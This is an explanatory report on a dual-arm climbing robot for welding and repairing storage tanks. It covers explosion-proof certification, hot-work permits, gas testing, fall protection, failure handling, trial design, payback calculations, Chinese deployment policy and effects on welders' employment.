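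A spark of about a quarter of a millijoule can ignite petrol vapour. A welding arc delivers more than ten million times that energy every second, so it can ignite the vapour just as easily when a robot holds the torch as when a person does.

### What an explosion-proof certificate covers

Ordinary electrical equipment can also ignite gas if a switch sparks or a motor casing gets hot. Clean Hydrogen Partnership's *Explosion gasometer* (2025) lists a light or camera without explosion protection as one possible cause of a gasholder explosion. A climbing robot's cameras, motors and circuits could ignite gas in the same way.

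Only one machine in the ROBOT++ brochure has an explosion-protection marking, the HighMate Ex, a crawler that cleans steel with high-pressure water. Its marking is "Ex d ib IIB T4 Gb":

- *d* means that a strong casing contains any explosion inside it and keeps the flame from spreading outside.
- *ib* means that some circuits carry too little energy to ignite gas, even after a fault.
- *IIB* covers gases that ignite about as easily as ethylene, but not hydrogen or acetylene.
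- *T4* limits surface temperatures to 135 °C.
- *Gb* allows use in zone 1, where explosive gas is likely to be present occasionally during normal operation.

The crawler would therefore have been unsuitable for the tank in Wisconsin, because its marking does not cover hydrogen.

In July, Jiangxi Daily reported that the company had recently obtained China's first explosion-proof certificate for a product of this kind. The article mentioned protected motors, circuits and casings but did not name the model, which may be the HighMate Ex or a newer robot. The brochure lists no explosion-proof marking for the company's welding or grinding crawlers, and no report attributes one to the dual-arm robot.

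A buyer should ask for the robot's explosion-proof certificate, because certificates apply to particular designs. R. STAHL's *GYJ22.1896X 防爆合格证* (2022) covers a specific model of control box and is valid for five years. A Shanghai test centre reviewed the drawings and tested a sample before issuing it. The "X" in its number means that special conditions apply. R. STAHL's certificate for a motor switch (2026) also sets limits of 690 volts and 32 amperes. If a new arm or tool is bolted to a certified robot, the certificate could stop covering it.

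Welding in flammable vapour would be unsafe even if the whole robot were certified. A casing can enclose a motor's sparks, but the welding arc has to be exposed to melt the seam. The steel at the seam reaches about 1,500 °C, far above the 135 °C limit. Grinding also throws sparks outside any casing.

Certification is more useful for inspection and cleaning. iGrow News' *ExRobotics Receives First UL 6260 Certification for Hazardous Location Inspection Robot* reports on the first approval under a new framework for remotely operated robots in hazardous places, which went to a robot that inspects plants and does not weld. On a used tank, a certified crawler could wash off rust and residue, and a welding robot could start after the crew had tested for gas. CSB's first recommendation is to avoid hot work where another method will do, and water can often replace grinding to remove rust.

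### From permit to first arc

The plant and the contractor first analyse the hazards together and brief the crew at the site. GB 30871 requires a permit for each kind of special work, even if one machine does all of it. Whoever approves a permit must do so at the work site. If the method changes, for example because a welder takes over from a broken-down robot, the plant must repeat the hazard analysis and issue a new permit.

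Every job also needs a trained attendant who watches the work and can stop it. The attendant may not do anything else or leave while work continues, so the robot's operator can't also be the attendant. An operator in a distant office would still need a colleague at the tank, and that colleague would need a place to stand outside the likely reach of a blast.

The crew then empties, isolates and cleans the tank. Code of China's *GB 30871-2022 Safety specifications of special work in hazardous chemicals enterprises* (2022) lists these steps among the plant's duties. For hot work on the outside, cleaning must include the inside of the wall behind the seam.

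The crew should then test for gas just before the work, close to where the arc will burn. In Oregon in 2009, workers at a food plant tested a tank only from its entrance and missed gas in a hidden space beneath it. The gas exploded and killed a welder. The crew should also test neighbouring tanks and any space that connects to the work area. GB 30871 requires continuous gas measurement and a video record for the strictest grade of hot work. Huainan's *淮南市动火作业安全管理指引*, a city guide for general industry, requires a new test after a break of 30 or 60 minutes, depending on the grade. Under that rule, the Arkansas crew would have had to test again after a one-hour lunch break.

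Under American fire-safety guidance, crews should stop work if flammable gas reaches 10% of the lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration that can burn. For petrol vapour, 10% of that limit is about 0.14% of the air. The robot could carry a detector near its torch, but a robot without explosion protection should not be the first machine to enter an untested tank.

The crew also has to check that the magnets will hold by measuring the plate, looking for loose rust, water and thick paint, and testing the robot near the ground with its arms extended.

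A safety line should be able to hold the robot if the magnets fail. The robot in Xinhua's report seems to have had none. ROBOT++'s window-cleaning robot, the Beebot Pro V20, has two backup cables. The company could use similar cables on the welding robot, though they would have to withstand heat and sparks from the torch.

Slack in the safety line greatly increases the force needed to stop a fall. If the 90 kg robot drops 1 m and the line stops it within 5 cm, the average force is about 18,500 N, or 21 times the robot's weight. A shock absorber that stretches by 50 cm reduces that to about 2,650 N. A reel that keeps the line tight would be better still. The anchor should be almost directly above the robot, because a robot that falls far to one side of it will swing along the wall.

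### Cables, sparks and the ground below

The power cable usually hangs below the robot, where sparks and hot metal fall. Spacers or a second line could hold it to one side. GB 30871 forbids joints in temporary cables that pass through places with a danger of fire or explosion. It also requires protection from sparks, an earth connection and a switch that cuts the power if current leaks.

Pangang Group's *8 大危险作业安全规范* (2022), a steel company's training leaflet, treats a welding machine more than 10 m from the weld as a separate hot-work location. If the robot welds near the top of the 16 m tank with its welding machine on the ground, the crew may have to protect both places against fire.

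The same leaflet forbids spray painting and cleaning with flammable solvents within 10 m of hot work, so the robot can't grind one patch with one hand while it paints another with the other hand. It has to stop grinding, let the steel cool and then paint. It also has to wait for the solvent to clear before it grinds nearby again, which makes it less attractive to finish each patch before moving on.

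Nobody should stand below the robot. 齐's lecture lists danger radii of 3, 4, 5 and 6 m for the four height bands, which gives 5 m for the top of the hypothetical tank. Sparks can land farther away. They take at least 1.8 seconds to fall 16 m, so a light one could drift about 14 m in a wind of 8 metres per second. The crew therefore needs to keep people out of a small zone and combustible material out of a larger one.

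A fire watch has to cover both sides of the wall, because heat passes through it. One person can watch the outside with an extinguisher while another person or a camera monitors the inside. A robot's camera can help with the watch, but it can't put out a fire. US workplace rules require the watch to continue for at least half an hour after welding ends.

### When power, signal or grip fails

The April reports do not explain how the dual-arm robot responds to failures. A sensible plan would look like this:

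| Failure | What the robot or its supply should do | What the crew should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power cut | Magnets hold and spring-loaded brakes close | Keep people away and tighten the safety line |
| Lost control signal | Arc off, tool away from the steel, arms and wheels locked | Reconnect before releasing the arms |
| Gas at 10% of the explosive limit | Arc and tools off, then all power off from a safe place | Leave, find the source and test again |
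| Slipping wheels | Tools off and wheels stopped | Lower the robot on its line |
| Snagged cable | Driving stops when the pull gets too high | Free the cable without standing below |

If the robot has no explosion protection, the crew needs to cut all its power in a gas alarm, not just the arc, because its motors and electronics could also ignite the gas. Permanent magnets let the crew do this without the robot losing its grip.

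The brakes need springs that close them when the current stops, because a brake that needs electricity to hold would release in a power cut. A buyer can test this near the ground by cutting the power while the robot carries its heaviest tools.

### What the robot adds, and who still has to climb

A 90 kg robot falling from 16 m lands with about 14 kilojoules of energy, as much as a small car moving at 17 km/h. A fall is more likely if the robot keeps climbing after its cable has caught on a bracket, because a 300 N pull from the cable uses up as much of the robot's grip as an extra 30 kg of weight.

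The magnets are also dangerous on the ground. They pull hard enough to crush a hand between the robot and the wall, and they could disturb a pacemaker. The crew should place the robot with a hoist, and should lock its arms while changing tools. GB 30871 does not require a lifting permit for loads under 10 tonnes, but the crew still has to analyse the risks and keep people out from under the load.

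Getting a robot into a tank can also be difficult. The HighMate Ex measures 740 × 1,018 × 510 mm, so even end-on it needs a round opening about 90 cm across, but many tank manholes are only 60 cm wide. Unless the tank has a larger door, workers would have to take the crawler apart and reassemble it inside, where they would be exposed to the bad air the robot was meant to keep them out of.

The robot may also make crews less careful. A supervisor who sees nobody on the wall may be tempted to shorten a gas test or let the attendant leave, even though people nearby and the tank are still at risk.

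People still have to work at height on many jobs. Fitters line up and tack the plates of a new tank, and riggers attach the safety line at the top. Someone may need to remove temporary brackets, work on the roof or check a doubtful weld by hand. If the robot jams halfway up, a technician may have to reach it in a lift basket. The crew should first secure the robot from above, because it is heavy and its grip may already be failing.

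## Measuring whether the robot does the job and pays for itself

A tank builder who uses the robot also pays for an operator, an attendant and riggers. If the robot welds twice as fast as a person but needs twice as many people, it saves no labour, so it is more useful to compare what whole crews finish in a shift with and without the robot.

### What to count

| Measure | How to count it |
| --- | --- |
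| Accepted weld | Metres of finished seam that pass inspection, per shift on site |
| Repairs | Share of the inspected length that someone has to cut out and weld again |
| Cleaning | Square metres per shift that reach the agreed grade, ready for paint |
| Interventions | Times per hour that a person takes over from the AI model or has to touch the robot |
| Set-up | Hours from unloading to the first useful work, plus every later move |
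| Stoppages | Number, length and cause, with bad weather listed separately |
| Staff | Hours worked by everyone the method needs, including the maker's own engineers |

Repair rates are easy to misread because they can be measured by X-ray image or by length of seam. Suppose inspectors take 100 images, each covering 30 cm of seam, and one shows a short flaw. The rate is 1% by image. If the welder cuts out 5 cm to repair the flaw, the rate is only 0.17% by length. A contract should specify which measure applies.

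Counting interventions is useful only while the AI model is in control. During teleoperation a person steers all the time, so staff hours per accepted metre are more informative. On the earlier assumptions, the robot finishes about 24 m of the hypothetical tank's seams a day, as much as two manual welders. Its operator, attendant and rigger work a total of 24 hours to do this, the same as the two welders and their attendant. Any saving then has to come from not needing the manual crew's scaffolding.

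RobotPlusPlus has published none of these seven measures for the dual-arm robot. Xinhua reported the robot's weight, number of joints and training hours, but not its output. The same article did give output for a grain-levelling robot, three of which level a 1,400 m² silo in less than a day. The same job takes three workers three days. *Seis brazos a la vez, soldando en paredes verticales* (2026), a report on the July exhibition in Beijing, gave no output figures for the dual-arm robot either.

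### A fair trial

The trial should compare three methods on one tank: a manual crew with its usual scaffolding, a set of single-purpose machines (a welding carriage and separate crawlers for grinding, cleaning and inspection), and the dual-arm robot. Plate thickness, wind and sunshine vary over the shell, so each method should be used on part of every course (horizontal ring of plates).

In each course of the hypothetical tank, the organisers could randomly assign nine of the ten vertical seams, three to each method, and keep the tenth for practice. They could divide each horizontal seam into three arcs of about 31 m, one per method, and rotate the methods from one seam to the next. Each method would then weld nearly 270 m. The builder's engineer would have to approve the welding order, because welding one side of a ring far ahead of the other can distort the ring.

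That much weld is enough to show large differences in quality but not small ones. It contains about 900 lengths of 30 cm. If 3% of the manual lengths and 1.5% of the robot's fail, that is 27 failures against 13 or 14, a gap barely large enough to distinguish from chance. Flaws also cluster, because one wrong setting can spoil several metres, so a careful buyer would want results from a second tank before relying on a difference of that size.

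The carriage has an advantage on long seams, so the trial also needs to include repair work. The organisers could pick 60 damaged patches, sort them into groups of three with similar size, height and obstacles, and randomly assign one patch in each group to each method. The robot should repair half of its patches using only one arm. If it finishes those nearly as fast as the others, the second arm is not worth its price.

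An inspector from outside the three teams should judge the welds from ultrasonic records and X-ray images that don't reveal which team made each weld. Each team's time should be measured from arrival to departure, including bad days. Economic Information Daily's *两部门启动实景实训行动* (2026) reports that the humanoid maker AgiBot livestreamed eight hours of production work from a tablet factory in Nanchang. Live video makes it hard to edit out a stoppage, though one shift is too short to show wear.

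The robot should also not have been trained on data from the trial tank. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, told the World Robot Conference in August that AI models approach 100% success in fixed settings after enough data collection and special training. He added that success drops very noticeably when the objects or surroundings change, according to 吴, 路 and colleagues (2026) in *2026世界机器人大会 专题*. A demonstration on the maker's test wall is therefore weak evidence of how the robot will perform on a customer's tank.

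### Which robot pays for itself in a year?

Deng, the manager at RobotPlusPlus's factory, told Jiangxi Daily that a conventional single-purpose robot pays for itself in about two years, while the company's multi-purpose robot does so in six to twelve months. Deng said that in a shipyard the multi-purpose robot rotates between rust removal, spraying, grinding and inspection, and is rarely idle.

This is probably not the dual-arm robot. A crawler with exchangeable tools fits the description better. Deng was talking about shipowners and did not include welding among the four rotating jobs. The robot the reporter saw change jobs had clip-on modules, and the article never mentions arms.

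Less idle time can explain the faster payback only if the single-purpose machines are idle much of the time. If both kinds of robot cost the same and earn the same per working hour, the humanoid must work twice as many hours per month to pay for itself in one year instead of two, and four times as many to do so in six months. The single-purpose machine would have to be idle at least half the time in the first case and at least three quarters of the time in the second.

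The company's sales give a rough price. In the first half of 2026 it sold more than 200 machines and sets of supporting equipment for over 100 million yuan, an average of around 500,000 yuan each. Sales rose 60% from a year earlier, and orders filled the production schedule until November. These figures cover all the company's products, and crawlers must account for nearly all of the sales because the dual-arm robot was still in small-batch production in June.

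Suppose a hull-cleaning crawler costs 500,000 yuan, needs 50,000 yuan of maintenance a year, and lets a crew of two do the work of five people who each cost 700 yuan a day. Before maintenance, it saves 2,100 yuan per working day. It pays for itself in two years if it works 143 days a year, and in about ten months if it works 300. Deng's claim is therefore believable for a busy crawler if the other tools earn as much as the cleaning head and add little to the price.

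Ma also reported another company claim, that hull-cleaning robots cut costs by 30% to 50%, which is consistent with the same example. If the crawler lasts five years, its cost per square metre is 30% below that of manual work when it works 143 days a year, and 46% below when it works 300. The saving is much smaller than one would expect from a fivefold gain in efficiency, because an hour of robot work costs more than an hour of a worker's time.

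### A payback example for the dual-arm robot

RobotPlusPlus has not published a price for the dual-arm robot. The following example assumes 800,000 yuan, which is the crawler's 500,000 plus an allowance for the torso and arms. The other assumptions are:

- The robot works 200 days a year and matches the output of two manual welders.
- Each worker costs 700 yuan a day, and scaffolding or lifts for the manual crew cost another 1,000.
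- The robot needs one operator and half of a rigger's time.
- Maintenance and insurance cost 80,000 yuan a year.
- The two methods have the same repair rate and the same costs for attendants, inspection and welding wire.

The manual crew costs 2,400 yuan a day and the robot's crew 1,050, so the robot saves 1,350. The payback time in years is

*T* = *P* / (*D s* − *K*)

where *P* is the price, *D* the number of working days a year, *s* the saving per day and *K* the yearly cost of maintenance and insurance. This gives 800,000 / (200 × 1,350 − 80,000) = 4.2 years, ignoring interest.

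| Change to the example | Saving per day | Payback time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,350 yuan | 4.2 years |
| 100 working days a year | 1,350 yuan | 15 years |
| 300 working days a year | 1,350 yuan | 2.5 years |
| Repair rate 5 percentage points higher | 750 yuan | 11 years |
| Two operators taking turns | 650 yuan | 16 years |
| One operator for two robots | 1,700 yuan | 3.1 years |
| Output of four welders | 2,750 yuan | 1.7 years |
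| Output of four welders, 300 days a year | 2,750 yuan | 1.1 years |

The row on repairs assumes that each one costs 150 yuan. A day's 24 m of weld contains 80 lengths of 30 cm, so a rise of 5 percentage points in the repair rate adds four repairs, or 600 yuan, a day. A robot is unlikely to last on building sites for the 11 years it would then need to pay for itself, so a modest fall in weld quality would eliminate the financial gain. Adding a second operator, which may be necessary because sessions in a VR headset are short, would also eliminate it.

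Even if it worked 300 days a year, the robot would have to save about 2,900 yuan a day to pay for itself in one year, or 5,600 yuan a day to do so in six months. Deng told Jiangxi Daily that buying one multi-purpose machine is like hiring four tradespeople. The dual-arm robot would have the skills of four tradespeople but not their output, because it usually does one job at a time and at most two.

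A builder with only one or two tanks a year would do better to rent the robot. In the example, a rental that includes maintenance saves money if it costs less than 1,350 yuan a day, or about 56 yuan per metre of weld. If the builder paid only for accepted metres, the robot's owner would also bear the cost of bad welds and idle days.

### Robots that have published results

The table compares figures from sources already discussed with figures from two new ones, Science and Technology Daily's *机器人“焊将”可开展一条龙焊接作业* (2026) and *UBTech*, a comment by MERICS, a German institute that researches China. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

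| Robot | Reported result | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RobotPlusPlus hull crawlers (Ma) | Five times as efficient as manual work | Ships |
| BingooRobot tank crawlers (Xinhua) | In use, but no output figures | Tanks and ships |
| COOEC welding robots (Xinhua) | Over 98% of welds pass first time; overall efficiency up by more than 40% | Factory |
| Sinopec pipe-welding robots (Science and Technology Daily) | Four times as fast as manual welding; all 320 welds on one project passed | Pipework for chemical plants |
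| UBTech Walker S2 humanoids (MERICS) | At most half as efficient as workers in January 2026 | Factory pilots |
| Dual-arm robot | None published | One known tank site |

The welding robots with good results do a narrow job in a prepared place, and their owners spent a long time getting ready. COOEC ran nearly 1,000 welding experiments and built a database of more than 500 process settings before putting its system into service. The Sinopec subsidiary introduced its first model in May 2023 and the current one in January 2026.

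Sinopec's perfect score of 320 passes is impressive, but it is still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 1%. The company's speed figure is more useful to a tank builder. Its robot finished 620 "diameter inches" of pipe joints in three days, a unit that adds up the diameters of all the pipes. Multiplying by π gives about 49 m of completed seam, or 16 m a day. The payback example assumes that the dual-arm robot welds 24 m a day, which is about 50% faster, while working from a base that clings to a wall. The pipes may have had thicker walls than the tank, but the comparison suggests that the payback example is optimistic.

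One operator monitors four of Sinopec's robots, while the dual-arm robot needs at least one dedicated operator while its arms are teleoperated. This difference matters more than speed, because a teleoperated robot working at half a person's pace needs a full-time operator to do half a worker's job. An autonomous humanoid at the same pace still adds output without taking up an operator's time.

Even humanoids that need no operator are hard to justify at current prices. MERICS's *Embodied AI* cites a calculation by Guotai Securities that a humanoid is worth buying at 160,000 yuan if a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year and the buyer wants the money back in two years. Chinese models cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. If the robot does only half a worker's job, the break-even price drops to 80,000 yuan unless it works a second shift. UBTech aims to reach 80% of human productivity by 2027,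 which would raise the break-even price to 128,000 yuan.

The dual-arm robot has an economic advantage over a factory humanoid because it replaces scaffolding as well as labour. For a 20 cm repair high on a shell, the welding takes minutes but putting up and taking down a scaffold can take days, so a robot that welds at half a person's speed would still finish sooner.

### Two arms or several simple machines

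Several crawlers can work on different parts of one shell at the same time. By the earlier estimates, grinding the hypothetical tank takes 27 hours, blasting it takes 13 and measuring its thickness takes 100. Three crawlers, each doing one job, would finish in about 100 hours. One robot doing the jobs in turn at the same rates would take 140 hours, and a broken wheel motor would stop all three jobs. Each crawler can also carry a heavier tool than an arm could hold.

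A single robot with arms suits scattered repairs better than four crawlers with one tool each. If it takes ten minutes to get a machine up to a damaged patch and line up its tool, the crawlers spend 40 minutes on positioning at every patch. The dual-arm robot carries two tools at once, so it goes up twice and spends 20 minutes, plus the time to change tools. The builder also transports, insures and stores one machine instead of four.

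This advantage depends on the robot handling varied work, which Wang said is what current AI models do worst. A single-purpose crawler avoids the problem because its work hardly changes. Until the model improves, a human operator has to handle the variation, and the operator's wage reduces the savings on machines.

Designs in between include a crawler with clip-on modules, which already offers several tools on one base, and the one-armed research climber described earlier, which cleaned steel to a high grade around stiffening rings. A second arm helps only with jobs that need two hands at once, such as holding a bracket while tacking it, or by saving trips to change tools. None of the reports on the dual-arm robot shows it holding a part with one hand while working on it with the other.

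PwC's *2026年智能机器人产业发展白皮书* (2026) predicts that industrial robots, wheeled or four-legged robots and humanoids will coexist for a long time, with a clear division of work. On tanks, it would make sense to use carriages and crawlers for the long seams and open walls of new construction, and the dual-arm robot for small, awkward repairs high up. A contractor with few such repairs would have little use for the dual-arm robot.

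### How Chinese policy encourages deployment

China has about 2 million industrial robots in its factories, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan, which has the second most. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 as a turn towards AI in physical machines.

In June 2026, the industry ministry and the commission that supervises centrally owned state companies launched a programme to move humanoids and other embodied-AI robots from demonstrations into routine work. The ministry's news account, 工信微报, published the full notice as *工信部、国资委启动2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动* (2026). Ten provinces and large cities must each select at least 20 real workplaces, and each participating state company must select at least ten. At each workplace, the owner works with a robot maker and its suppliers to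 set measurable goals, adapt the site and collect training data.

The site's owner or an outside body then assesses the robot's success rate, efficiency, safety and economic viability. Robots that pass are to be introduced at similar sites. The notice also encourages leasing, payment by results and robot insurance, and calls for exit arrangements where the technology or the work changes quickly. China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* describes the programme as a state-led mechanism for scaling up rather than another round of demonstrations.

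The form for the programme's work plans includes an example of specific goals for a robot that plugs test cables into battery packs. The robot has to recognise plugs and sockets correctly at least 98% of the time, place the plug to within 0.5 mm, finish in 15 seconds and succeed in 99% of attempts. RobotPlusPlus and a tank owner could set similar targets, such as 20 m of accepted weld per shift with at most 2% of it repaired.

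No known report links the dual-arm robot to the programme, but it would fit the category for special-purpose work. The form has boxes for wheeled humanoids and for those with neither legs nor wheels. The ten regions include Zhejiang, where RobotPlusPlus is based, but not Hebei, where the robot made its debut. Other provinces may also submit plans.

Quotas can also encourage deployments that work less well than reports suggest. A state company that has to fill ten places and may test its own robots has a reason to set easy targets. Outside testing would make the results more convincing, as would requiring the company to publish failed tests as well as passed ones. Participants had to report their results to the government by 30 November.

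Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) describes the headline target as more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use, but the notice itself refers to the capacity to deploy on a scale of ten thousand. According to Liao's *China's humanoid robots move from exhibition floors to real-world applications* (2026), China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year. But a shipped robot may end up in a laboratory, a training centre or a reception hall, so shipments are a weak measure of productive work.

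Local governments also subsidise robots. Shanghai's Minhang district pays up to 30% of the cost of developing core robot parts, capped at 30 million yuan, and supports companies that buy and adapt embodied-AI products. MERICS reports that other places also subsidise up to 30% of the cost of automation projects or offer discounts on humanoids. A 30% discount on the dual-arm robot in the example would shorten the payback time from 4.2 years to 2.9. Taxpayers would cover part of the cost, but the total would stay the same, so a builder should also calculate the payback time without the subsidy.

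### What happens to welders' jobs

No published figures show how the dual-arm robot has affected employment, and one robot on one site can't have had much effect. The nearest evidence comes from the CSCEC subsidiary's steel plant, where robots took over welding at height, rust removal and heavy transport, and workers moved to supervising equipment and checking quality, according to People's Daily Online. The news site did not give the number of workers before and after the change.

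If Sinopec's figures are right, each pipe-welding robot works four times as fast as a person and one operator watches four robots, so that operator oversees the output of 16 manual welders. People still have to prepare and maintain the line, so fewer than 15 jobs would disappear. The dual-arm robot would save far less labour for now, with one and a half people replacing two in the payback example.

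Employers say they can't find enough welders. Science and Technology Daily reports a shortage of highly skilled welders in petrochemical construction, and Zhang Minglu, chairman of BingooRobot, told Xinhua that robots are critical to solving a chronic shortage of people for dangerous work such as welding and spraying. Zhang sells such robots, but his account agrees with the newspaper's. Where jobs are unfilled, a robot's first effect is to get work done that would otherwise wait.

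The shortage protects scaffolders and labourers less, because the robot makes their work unnecessary rather than easier. MERICS says many of China's nearly 300 million migrant workers have insecure jobs and no safety net, and cites estimates that robots could replace at least 70% of manufacturing jobs. A Chinese planning document from August 2025 calls for people to think of AI as "empowerment" instead of "substitution". The government pays more attention to job losses in its latest five-year plan, but MERICS sees no intention of building a welfare state to support people who lose their jobs.

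Robots could also worsen the shortage of skilled welders. Beginners usually learn on simple, accessible seams, which are the easiest to automate. If robots weld those, fewer people will gain the experience to do difficult repairs or to steer a robot through them. A builder could help prevent this by keeping some simple seams for apprentices, though the job would take longer.
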